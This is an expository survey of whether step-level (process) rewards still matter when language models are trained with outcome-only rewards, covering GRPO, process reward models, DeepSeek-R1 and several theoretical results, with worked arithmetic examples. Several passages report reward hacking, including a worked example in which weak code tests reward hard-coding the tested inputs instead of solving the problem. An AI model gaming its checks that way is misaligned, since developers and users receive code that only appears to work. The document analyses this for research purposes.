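# Whether process supervision survives training on outcome rewards alone

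## Process rewards, outcome rewards and three meanings of "survive"

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving it feedback on the individual steps it takes to reach a result. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. The distinction matters for language models because many now write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have to choose whether to reward the answer, the reasoning, or some mixture of the two.

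In recent years the prominent choice has been to reward only the answer. A program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and nobody grades the steps. People disagree about whether step-level feedback still has a place in this kind of training, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

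A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the training that follows into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning moves it towards answers that people prefer. The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on tasks whose results a program can check. Imitation works token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response, and training then makes that response more or less likely.

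The model in this setting is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action in a situation. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. For a model working on a maths problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, defines the situation as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each line of reasoning as one action. For an agent, a model that works over many turns with tools such as a web browser, an action is a whole turn, and the situation includes whatever the tools returned.

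A *trajectory* is the full sequence from prompt to end, and a *reward* is a number assigned to all or part of a trajectory. In each round of training, the policy produces some trajectories, a program or another model computes their rewards, and an *update* shifts $\theta$ to make highly rewarded actions more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. Training uses no worked solutions, so only the reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

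### One solution under two kinds of reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. For a problem $x$ and a trajectory $\tau$,

$$R(x,\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, replaced the learned reward model used in preference tuning with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. Training is outcome-only when such rewards, plus at most a format check, are the only signal used to update the model.

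A step reward is a number for one intermediate step, given the problem and the steps before it:

$$r_t = r(x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a_t).$$

A solution with three steps has three of them. Take this problem: Nina has 10 euros, spends 4 on lunch, then buys 3 metres of ribbon at 1.50 euros a metre. How much is left? Suppose a model writes:

1. After lunch Nina has 10 − 4 = 6 euros.
2. The ribbon costs length plus price, 3 + 1.50 = 4.50 euros.
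3. She has 6 − 4.50 = 1.50 euros left.

The answer is right, but the second step is wrong because it adds the ribbon's length and price instead of multiplying them. The error doesn't change the answer because 3 + 1.50 happens to equal 3 × 1.50. With four metres, the same method would give 5.50 instead of 6. The outcome reward is 1, and the step rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 1. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens using trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

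### Why every token gets the same credit

Someone has to turn that single outcome reward into an instruction for each token. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and from these comes an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than its group:

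$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update then works with one score per token,

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t},$$

and pushes up the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow band around 1. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far in one round. The part with $D_{i,t}$, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift away from a fixed reference copy of the model. The ratio carries the index $t$, for the token, but the advantage carries only $i$, for the answer. Every token in an answer therefore gets the same credit.

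Suppose the group contains four attempts at Nina's problem, and only the one above reaches the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three have about −0.58 each. The update makes the whole successful solution more likely, including its mistaken sentence about length plus price. If another attempt multiplied 3 by 1.50 correctly but then made a mistake in the subtraction, the update makes its multiplication step less likely.

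Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so "following recent practice". Without the division, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, still uniform within each answer. When all four attempts fail, or all succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

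Credit in GRPO is not always uniform. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that when several answers in a group open with identical text, their credits combine on the shared part. Suppose the successful attempt and one failed attempt both begin with the same sentence about lunch. The update adds +1.73 and −0.58 on those tokens, an average of 0.58 per answer, which is the same as rewarding the sentence with the success rate of the answers that start with it. The proof assumes a loss averaged over all tokens in the group and a single update per batch, and Sullivan and Koller found that such overlaps are frequent in training. GRPO therefore contains a kind of step reward, but that reward is based entirely on outcomes, and a mistaken step that appears only in one successful answer, like the one about the ribbon, still receives the full +1.73.

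*DeepSeekMath* also described a version of GRPO that uses process rewards instead of outcome rewards. A model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. The advantage of a token in the first of Nina's three lines therefore includes the rewards for all three, while that of a token in her last line includes only the last line's reward.

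### How developers build a process reward model

A person cannot grade every line during training, so developers usually get step rewards from a process reward model (PRM). They collect step labels once and train the PRM to predict such labels for new solutions.

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They labeled every step before it "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Nina's solution would get 1, 0, 0 under this scheme, since the label after each step describes the whole solution up to that point. The dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral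 for steps that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. Their supervision also stopped at the first wrong step.

The PRM itself is typically a language model that outputs, after each step, a probability $q_t$ that the step is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_{t}\big[\hat{y}_t \log q_t + (1-\hat{y}_t)\log(1-q_t)\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the label, 1 or 0. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the label that the annotator chose. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. If a PRM gave Nina's three lines 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution would score 0.086, and one bad step would have sunk it.

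An outcome reward model (ORM) is built like a process reward model but trained on different labels. It learns to predict from a solution whether the final answer is correct, which is useful when no answer key is available. Nina's solution would be labeled a success in its training data. Lightman and colleagues note that automatic grading misgrades solutions of this kind. Unlike an ORM, the checker in RLVR compares the final answer with an answer key.

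### Soundness rewards and progress rewards

Human labels for each step are expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from the end of a step and score the step by how often the final answer is right. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that process reward models (PRMs) trained on these scores predict something different from PRMs trained on human judgements of correctness. Using the same name for both has caused a good deal of confusion.

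A *soundness reward* pays for a step that is correct or acceptable in itself. A *progress reward* pays for how much the step raises the estimated chance of a good outcome. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, gave the second idea its standard form. Let $Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$ be the chance that a model $\mu$, which they call the prover, reaches the right answer after step $a_t$. The progress reward is the change from the step before:

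$$A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

With invented but plausible chances, and a starting chance of 0.60 before the model has written anything, Nina's solution looks like this:

| Step | Soundness reward | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10 − 4 = 6 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2. 3 + 1.50 = 4.50 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 3. 6 − 4.50 = 1.50 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

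The wrong step earns the largest progress reward because it puts the correct number on the page. The progress rewards add up to 0.40, the final outcome minus the starting chance of a correct answer, as they would for any other solution to this problem that ended in the right answer. Progress rewards spread the outcome over the steps without separately requiring the steps to be true.

Setlur and colleagues regard this as a strength. They think a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and that step rewards should serve the final result. Uesato and colleagues considered wrong steps behind a right answer a problem in themselves, for instance when a student reads the solution to learn the method. The two groups disagree about the purpose of step rewards, and an experiment showing that progress rewards speed up training does not settle whether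 soundness rewards make reasoning more reliable.

### What it would mean for process supervision to survive

One sense of "survive" is *use*, meaning that developers still train with step-level methods, which can be checked in published recipes. Sullivan and Koller describe the adoption of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning as limited, and knew of only four earlier works that ran GRPO with step-level rewards. They blame the cost of labels and reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct answers, strengthened the case for training without PRMs. PRMs can still be used outside training. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for picking among candidate solutions while a model is answering, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement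 learning.

Another sense is *persistence*, which is whether the effects of training on steps last when a developer stops it and continues with outcome rewards alone. The question applies even to models never trained with a PRM, because Uesato and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions as process-based, and such fine-tuning commonly comes before RLVR. The GRPO formula does not directly preserve what the model learned from those solutions. Two attempts with the same answer get the same advantage however different their reasoning, so outcome rewards favor sound steps only if they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. Otherwise, only the penalty for drift from the reference model helps preserve them. The natural test is to measure trace error before and after the outcome-only phase.

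The remaining sense is *steering*. Here both rewards enter the same update, as in the sum

$$R(x,\tau) + \alpha\sum_t r_t,$$

and the question is whether the step term still changes what the model learns when the outcome term is much larger. It may not. Setlur and colleagues show that if the prover is the very model in training, the progress term pushes the policy where the outcome reward was already pushing it. A prover so strong that it can recover from any step fails as well, because its chance of success hardly moves and the progress rewards are close to zero.

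A soundness reward with a small weight has a less predictable effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Nina's solution scores 1.2 in total and a fully sound solution with the same answer scores 1.3, a small difference compared with the 1 for a correct answer. But when every attempt in a group is correct, only the soundness rewards differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that difference count about as much as a difference in correctness would in a mixed group. The influence of a step reward can therefore depend on how often the model already succeeds, as well as on $\alpha$.

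The answer can differ between these meanings, even for the same model. A lab that has dropped its PRM may still have a model whose steps are sound because of earlier training. Another lab may keep computing step rewards that no longer change anything.

### Why sparse rewards make the questions pressing

*DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and cites a software engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The environment may return only the raw results of actions until a single pass or fail at the end. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories, but over dozens of turns in a failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as all the correct actions after it.

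Long tasks therefore strengthen the case for some feedback on steps. They also make steps harder to judge, since a search query or a file edit rarely has a single known correct answer. Two researchers coded 42 papers in full for Zhang's survey, and in 32 of them the proposed method had to deal with intermediate steps whose correctness was unavailable or known only through a proxy.

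## The case that outcome rewards are enough

People who think outcome rewards are enough can agree that sound reasoning matters. They claim that a model mostly gets hard problems right by reasoning soundly, so rewarding right answers will also produce sound reasoning. Answers are checked by a program with an answer key or a set of tests, which is usually harder to exploit than a model that grades steps. If they are right, step rewards might speed up training, but they would produce the same result and give the model something extra to exploit.

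### A model trained on answers alone

The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program checked the result against the known answer or with test cases. For format, the model only had to put its reasoning between two designated tags, regardless of what the reasoning said.

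The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, describes the training in more detail. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training, although nobody had shown the model examples of such self-correction. Word counts don't measure whether reasoning is sound, but the increase suggests that outcome rewards can change how a model reasons as well as what it answers.

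Very little kept R1-Zero close to its starting point. The penalty for drift had a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. For most of the run, the penalty therefore measured drift from a model that outcome rewards had already changed. With these settings, it would do little to preserve habits that a model had learned from earlier process supervision.

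The approach spread quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an outside researcher who calls the model "quite influential". The method appeals partly because it suits maths and code well. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that checking answers against a key doesn't depend on subjective preferences, unlike rewarding pleasant or helpful text.

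### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

Guo and colleagues used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, whether it scored steps or outcomes. They had seen models exploit such rewards during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining a reward model in response would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

The Nature supplement lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a given step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources.

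Long chains of thought make the labeling problem worse. If a model makes a mistake in line 3 and repairs it in line 9, the labels that Uesato and colleagues used count everything from line 3 onwards as incorrect, including the repair. Progress rewards have a similar difficulty. According to the supplement, a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer, struggles with long reasoning because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote. The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, in which a value model guides a search through partial answers. It helped when the model was answering questions, but they couldn't get the value model and the policy to keep improving each other.

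This is weaker evidence against PRMs than it might sound. The supplement gives no scores for the PRM runs. Its one graph of reward hacking shows a different learned reward, for helpfulness, rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. The researchers found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding searches, and they caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work. After trying both kinds of reward, they made the practical judgement that the benefit of a PRM didn't justify the extra computation in their large-scale training. Other groups have since tested the exploitation of PRMs directly.

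### Mixed languages and the making of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, probably because the base model had learned from text in both languages. Rewarding answers that match an answer key does not discourage this switching.

For R1, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which they call cold-start data. They then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward:

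$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

A 200-word solution with 30 words in the wrong language gets a language reward of 0.85. The researchers added this directly to the reward for the answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the language reward mixed languages steadily more in its reasoning as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

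This was a reward on the reasoning text itself, so R1's training was not outcome-only, even though the reward had nothing to do with whether the reasoning was correct. R1 also went through another round of supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning that included learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model looked only at the final summary, to limit its interference with the reasoning, but the harmlessness model looked at the reasoning too. R1-Zero is therefore the better example for anyone arguing that outcomes suffice. The scores, in percent, give that argument some support:

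| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

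The model trained without worked examples still beats the final R1 on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. The model that started from cold-start data scored much lower in maths before reinforcement learning, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's small size. But R1 is clearly better at programming and following instructions. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to any one change.

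Outcome rewards also needed a strong model to start from. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the DeepSeek team saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths did improve later. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning the same base model on reasoning written by R1 instead raised the score to 72.6%. For a model of that size, imitating good worked solutions took less compute and worked better, though those solutions came from a model that had itself learned mostly from outcomes.

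### Why right answers favor sound reasoning

High scores don't establish that the reasoning behind them is sound. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, under two assumptions, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Take one question, and let $p$ be the share of the model's attempts in which the reasoning is correct, by which Wen and colleagues mean logically accurate and complete. Attempts with correct reasoning reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$. Attempts with incorrect reasoning reach it with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the mean reward is close to

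$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta,$$

and, because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is close to $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Under GRPO's formula, the average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

and that of an attempt with incorrect reasoning is

$$\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

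Since $p$, $1-p$ and $\sigma$ are positive, the signs depend only on whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, because a model trained on a great deal of text should be more likely to reach a right answer from correct reasoning than from incorrect reasoning. They also assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers, so that $\sigma$ isn't zero.

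Suppose $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Out of 100 attempts, 40 have correct reasoning, and 36 of those reach the right answer. The other 60 have incorrect reasoning, and 18 of those also reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.498. Correct reasoning therefore has an average advantage of about +0.72 and incorrect reasoning about −0.48, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

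Outcome rewards can improve a model's reasoning without penalising any lucky solution. All 54 right answers, including the 18 lucky ones, get an advantage of about +0.92, and all 46 wrong answers get about −1.08. Incorrect reasoning still has a negative average advantage because 42 of the 60 attempts that use it fail. If training raises $p$ to 0.8 while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, only 6 of 78 right answers rest on incorrect reasoning, and trace error drops from one third (18 of 54) to about 8%.

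An average over all incorrect reasoning can hide a flawed shortcut that often succeeds, though. Suppose a quarter of the 60 flawed attempts use a shortcut that works 70% of the time, while the rest succeed about 17% of the time. Then $\beta$ is still 0.3, but the shortcut beats the group mean of 0.54, so it gets an average advantage of about +0.32 and training reinforces it. Defenders of outcome rewards can reasonably reply that correct reasoning gets +0.72 and spreads faster, so the mean reward keeps rising, and once it passes 0.7, training starts to discourage the shortcut. This works as long as correct reasoning succeeds more often than the best available shortcut, which is a stronger condition than the theorem's $\alpha > \beta$.

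The derivation would also work for any other feature of an answer. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain that R1-Zero's answers grew because longer reasoning was more often right. Language mixing fits the same pattern. The simpler explanation seems to be that mixing made little difference to the chance of a right answer, so the outcome reward did nothing to stop it. Wen and colleagues instead attribute it to weak logical habits in the base model, but a solution that switches between English and Chinese can be perfectly logical.

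### When the checker pays for bad reasoning

Now suppose the model is writing code and the tests are weak. It can pass many of them by handling the tested inputs as special cases instead of solving the problem. Honest attempts at a hard problem pass 60% of the time and tailored ones pass 80% of the time, so $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Everything else stays as before:

| Per 100 attempts | Reliable checker | Exploitable checker |
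|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning that passes | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Incorrect reasoning that passes | 18 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Mean reward | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation | 0.498 | 0.449 |
| Average advantage, correct reasoning | +0.72 | −0.27 |
| Average advantage, incorrect reasoning | −0.48 | +0.18 |

The signs reverse. The same algorithm now makes honest solutions rarer with each update, and more training makes matters worse.

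Outcome rewards also do very little in the region in between. If a question is so easy that incorrect reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and correct reasoning 95%, the average advantages shrink to about +0.11 for correct reasoning and −0.07 for incorrect reasoning. Once every attempt succeeds, the advantages are zero, and the updates do not correct any remaining bad reasoning.

Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. A base model may have learned wrong ideas that happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce them. They suggest human feedback, or training on solutions from another source, as possible remedies. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also caution, in their Nature supplement, that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward. For tasks without one, such as writing, they relied on supervised data and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement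 learning.

The case for outcome rewards therefore depends on the task. For a maths problem with a single numerical answer that is hard to guess, $\alpha$ is probably well above $\beta$. The gap is smaller for a yes-or-no question, where a random guess is right half the time. For a software task with incomplete tests, nobody can assume in advance that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

### Counting sound solutions

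Wen and colleagues also tried to measure whether outcome-only training improves reasoning in practice, in response to a finding by Yue and colleagues that seemed to undercut RLVR. The debate usually relies on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. Trained models do better with one attempt, but Yue and colleagues found that the base models catch up, and often overtake them, when $K$ is large. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

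The reply from Wen and colleagues is that many of the base model's right answers are lucky. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model makes $G$ attempts and $D$ of them meet both conditions, the measure is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts picked at random from the $G$ contain no such success. For example, if two of four attempts have the right answer and one of those two also has correct reasoning, Pass@2 is about 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

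They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers trained from it with a method similar to GRPO. On Pass@K, the base model caught up as expected. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

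The results at high $K$ are better evidence about reasoning than CoT-Pass@1, which will usually be higher for a model with more right answers even if the same share of them rests on bad reasoning. When the base model matches the trained model on answers after hundreds of attempts but still trails on sound solutions, some of its right answers must have come from reasoning that the judge rejected. In one printed example, the base model gets the correct answer, 480, to a geometry problem after wrongly assuming that a rhombus is a square.

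The difference was smaller on two older maths tests, where the base model already solved the problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model was trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning, which is one minus the trace error if the judge can be trusted. This share rose slowly from the first steps and kept rising on both easy and hard questions. By about step 180, the model was answering most of the easy training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. That fits the vanishing advantages on easy questions. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers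 with sound reasoning.

### How far to trust the judge

Wen and colleagues couldn't check so many solutions by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It has only 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the models whose solutions it checked, though it was trained on the outputs of a much larger model. It checked each solution three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three. The trained model did well even under the strictest rule.

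Repetition helps with random errors. If the judge wrongly approved a flawed solution 20% of the time, independently on each reading, it would approve it all three times in 0.8% of cases. But if the judge doesn't understand why a step is wrong, it may well approve that step every time. The researchers acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself.

The setup may also favor the trained model in two ways. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so a short solution can fail without containing a false statement. This is stricter than trace error, which counts only wrong steps, and it might penalise a terse base model more than a model that has learned to explain at length. The judge may also miss errors in the trained model's longer solutions. The published case studies are good evidence that it can catch bad reasoning, but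 they don't show how often it misses such errors, because they all cover solutions by the base model in which it found real faults.

For these reasons, the result is best read as moderate evidence that RLVR improved reasoning in one 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The comparison didn't include training with step rewards, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

### How much information the final reward contains

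*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome rewards doesn't take far more data than learning from process supervision. This addresses the concern that, even if outcome rewards favor the right behavior, a learner given only one number for a long trajectory would have to see almost every possible trajectory to find out which steps matter.

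They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. With process supervision, the record includes a reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it includes only the total. The learner can try to recover the missing step rewards by looking for a function $\hat r$ whose values add up to the right totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2,$$

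where $H$ is the number of steps. It can then fill in the estimated rewards and use any algorithm that requires step rewards.

The learner might give step 3 too much credit and step 7 too little, and the errors could cancel, leaving the total correct. A new policy that kept step 3 but changed step 7 would then get a misleading score. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't be large when trajectories cross. If many recorded trajectories enter the same situation by different routes and leave it by different routes, the error on any route in would have to cancel the error on every route out, which is possible only if the errors are nearly the same on all the routes.

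For a new policy, the gap between its true reward and the learner's estimate is then at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the recordings did.

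The saving comes from coverage. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, where the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. If the recorded policy chooses at random and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each step, the new policy takes each action it chooses twice as often as the recorded policy does, so $C = 2$. If the learner had to compare whole trajectories instead, the ratio would be $2^{20}$, or about a million. Researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on this larger ratio.

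In this bound, however, a task with twice as many steps needs eight times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. Jia and colleagues count outcome and process supervision as equally hard "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can still mean many more trajectories for an agent that takes dozens of turns.

Language models raise a more serious problem. When each action is a token and the situation is all the text so far, each situation can be reached by only one route. Jia and colleagues point out, in discussing a related training method, that covering situations then becomes the same as covering whole trajectories. In the example above, $C$ would rise from 2 to a million. Process supervision faces the same coverage problem, so this doesn't favor it over outcome rewards. But the guarantee is then too weak to reassure someone who trains a model to write long chains of thought.

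### Progress rewards lead to the same policy

Jia and colleagues also prove a result that bears on the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. It shows that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest outcome reward. As in Nina's example, the advantages add up, on average, to the outcome reward minus a starting value that is the same for every new policy.

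The same isn't true of the raw chance of success, the $Q$ in Setlur's formula. Suppose a model can write a simple program that passes 90% of the tests, or an ambitious one that can pass all of them but that the prover usually gets wrong. After the first step, the prover's expected score is 0.9 for the simple program and 0.2 for the ambitious one. If the second step is done well, the scores are 0.9 and 1.0. Adding up $Q$ over both steps gives 1.8 for the simple program and 1.2 for the ambitious one, which ranks the worse program higher. Adding up the changes in $Q$ from a common starting value $v$ gives $0.9 - v$ and $1.0 - v$, which ranks them correctly.

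If a step reward doesn't change which policy is best, a developer with unlimited training can do without it. But training is never unlimited, and step rewards may still help a model learn faster. Jia and colleagues attribute the observed performance gap between the two approaches to limitations of the algorithms, so a better algorithm might close it with or without step rewards.

### What a high reward leaves undecided

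In the theorems of Jia and colleagues, step rewards are either parts of the total reward or estimates derived from it. The theorems don't cover soundness rewards, which depend on something the total doesn't include. A policy that always produced Nina's solution, with its ribbon error, would be optimal under the total reward. Someone would have to check the steps to make the total lower for unsound solutions.

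Wen and colleagues' argument closes part of this gap, and it is stronger when training covers many different problems. A model that keeps adding lengths to prices will lose rewards on other questions, so training will discourage the habit. Outcome rewards may well be enough for errors like this one, which eventually produce wrong answers.

They offer much less protection against errors that don't make the final answer wrong. A proof can skip a difficult case and still arrive at the right number. A model can guess a pattern from small examples, get the right answer, and then write a justification that doesn't hold. An answer checker gives both the same score as a rigorous solution. The theorems can't establish whether such errors become more common during outcome-only training, and some researchers have measured reasoning that gets worse.

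## The case for rewarding steps as well as results

Supporters of step rewards point to solutions like Nina's, in which a wrong step leads to a right answer. They think outcome rewards leave too many of these solutions uncorrected, and that anyone who reads or relies on the reasoning needs more than a correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome rewards on a language task, and later researchers still debate their results.

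### Similar answers, different reasoning

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions. For the process-based version, they fine-tuned the model on the worked solutions. For the outcome-based version, they put five worked examples in the prompt, had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. This method, called expert iteration, trains the model only on successful attempts, whereas GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely.

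On the test problems, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer. The outcome-based model was wrong 23.5% of the time and the process-based model 22.3%. That is a good result for outcome supervision, which needed at most four tokens of labels per problem instead of hundreds. But trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-based model and 11.4% for the other. Both kinds of error fell when a reward model chose among the 96 solutions:

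| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
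| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

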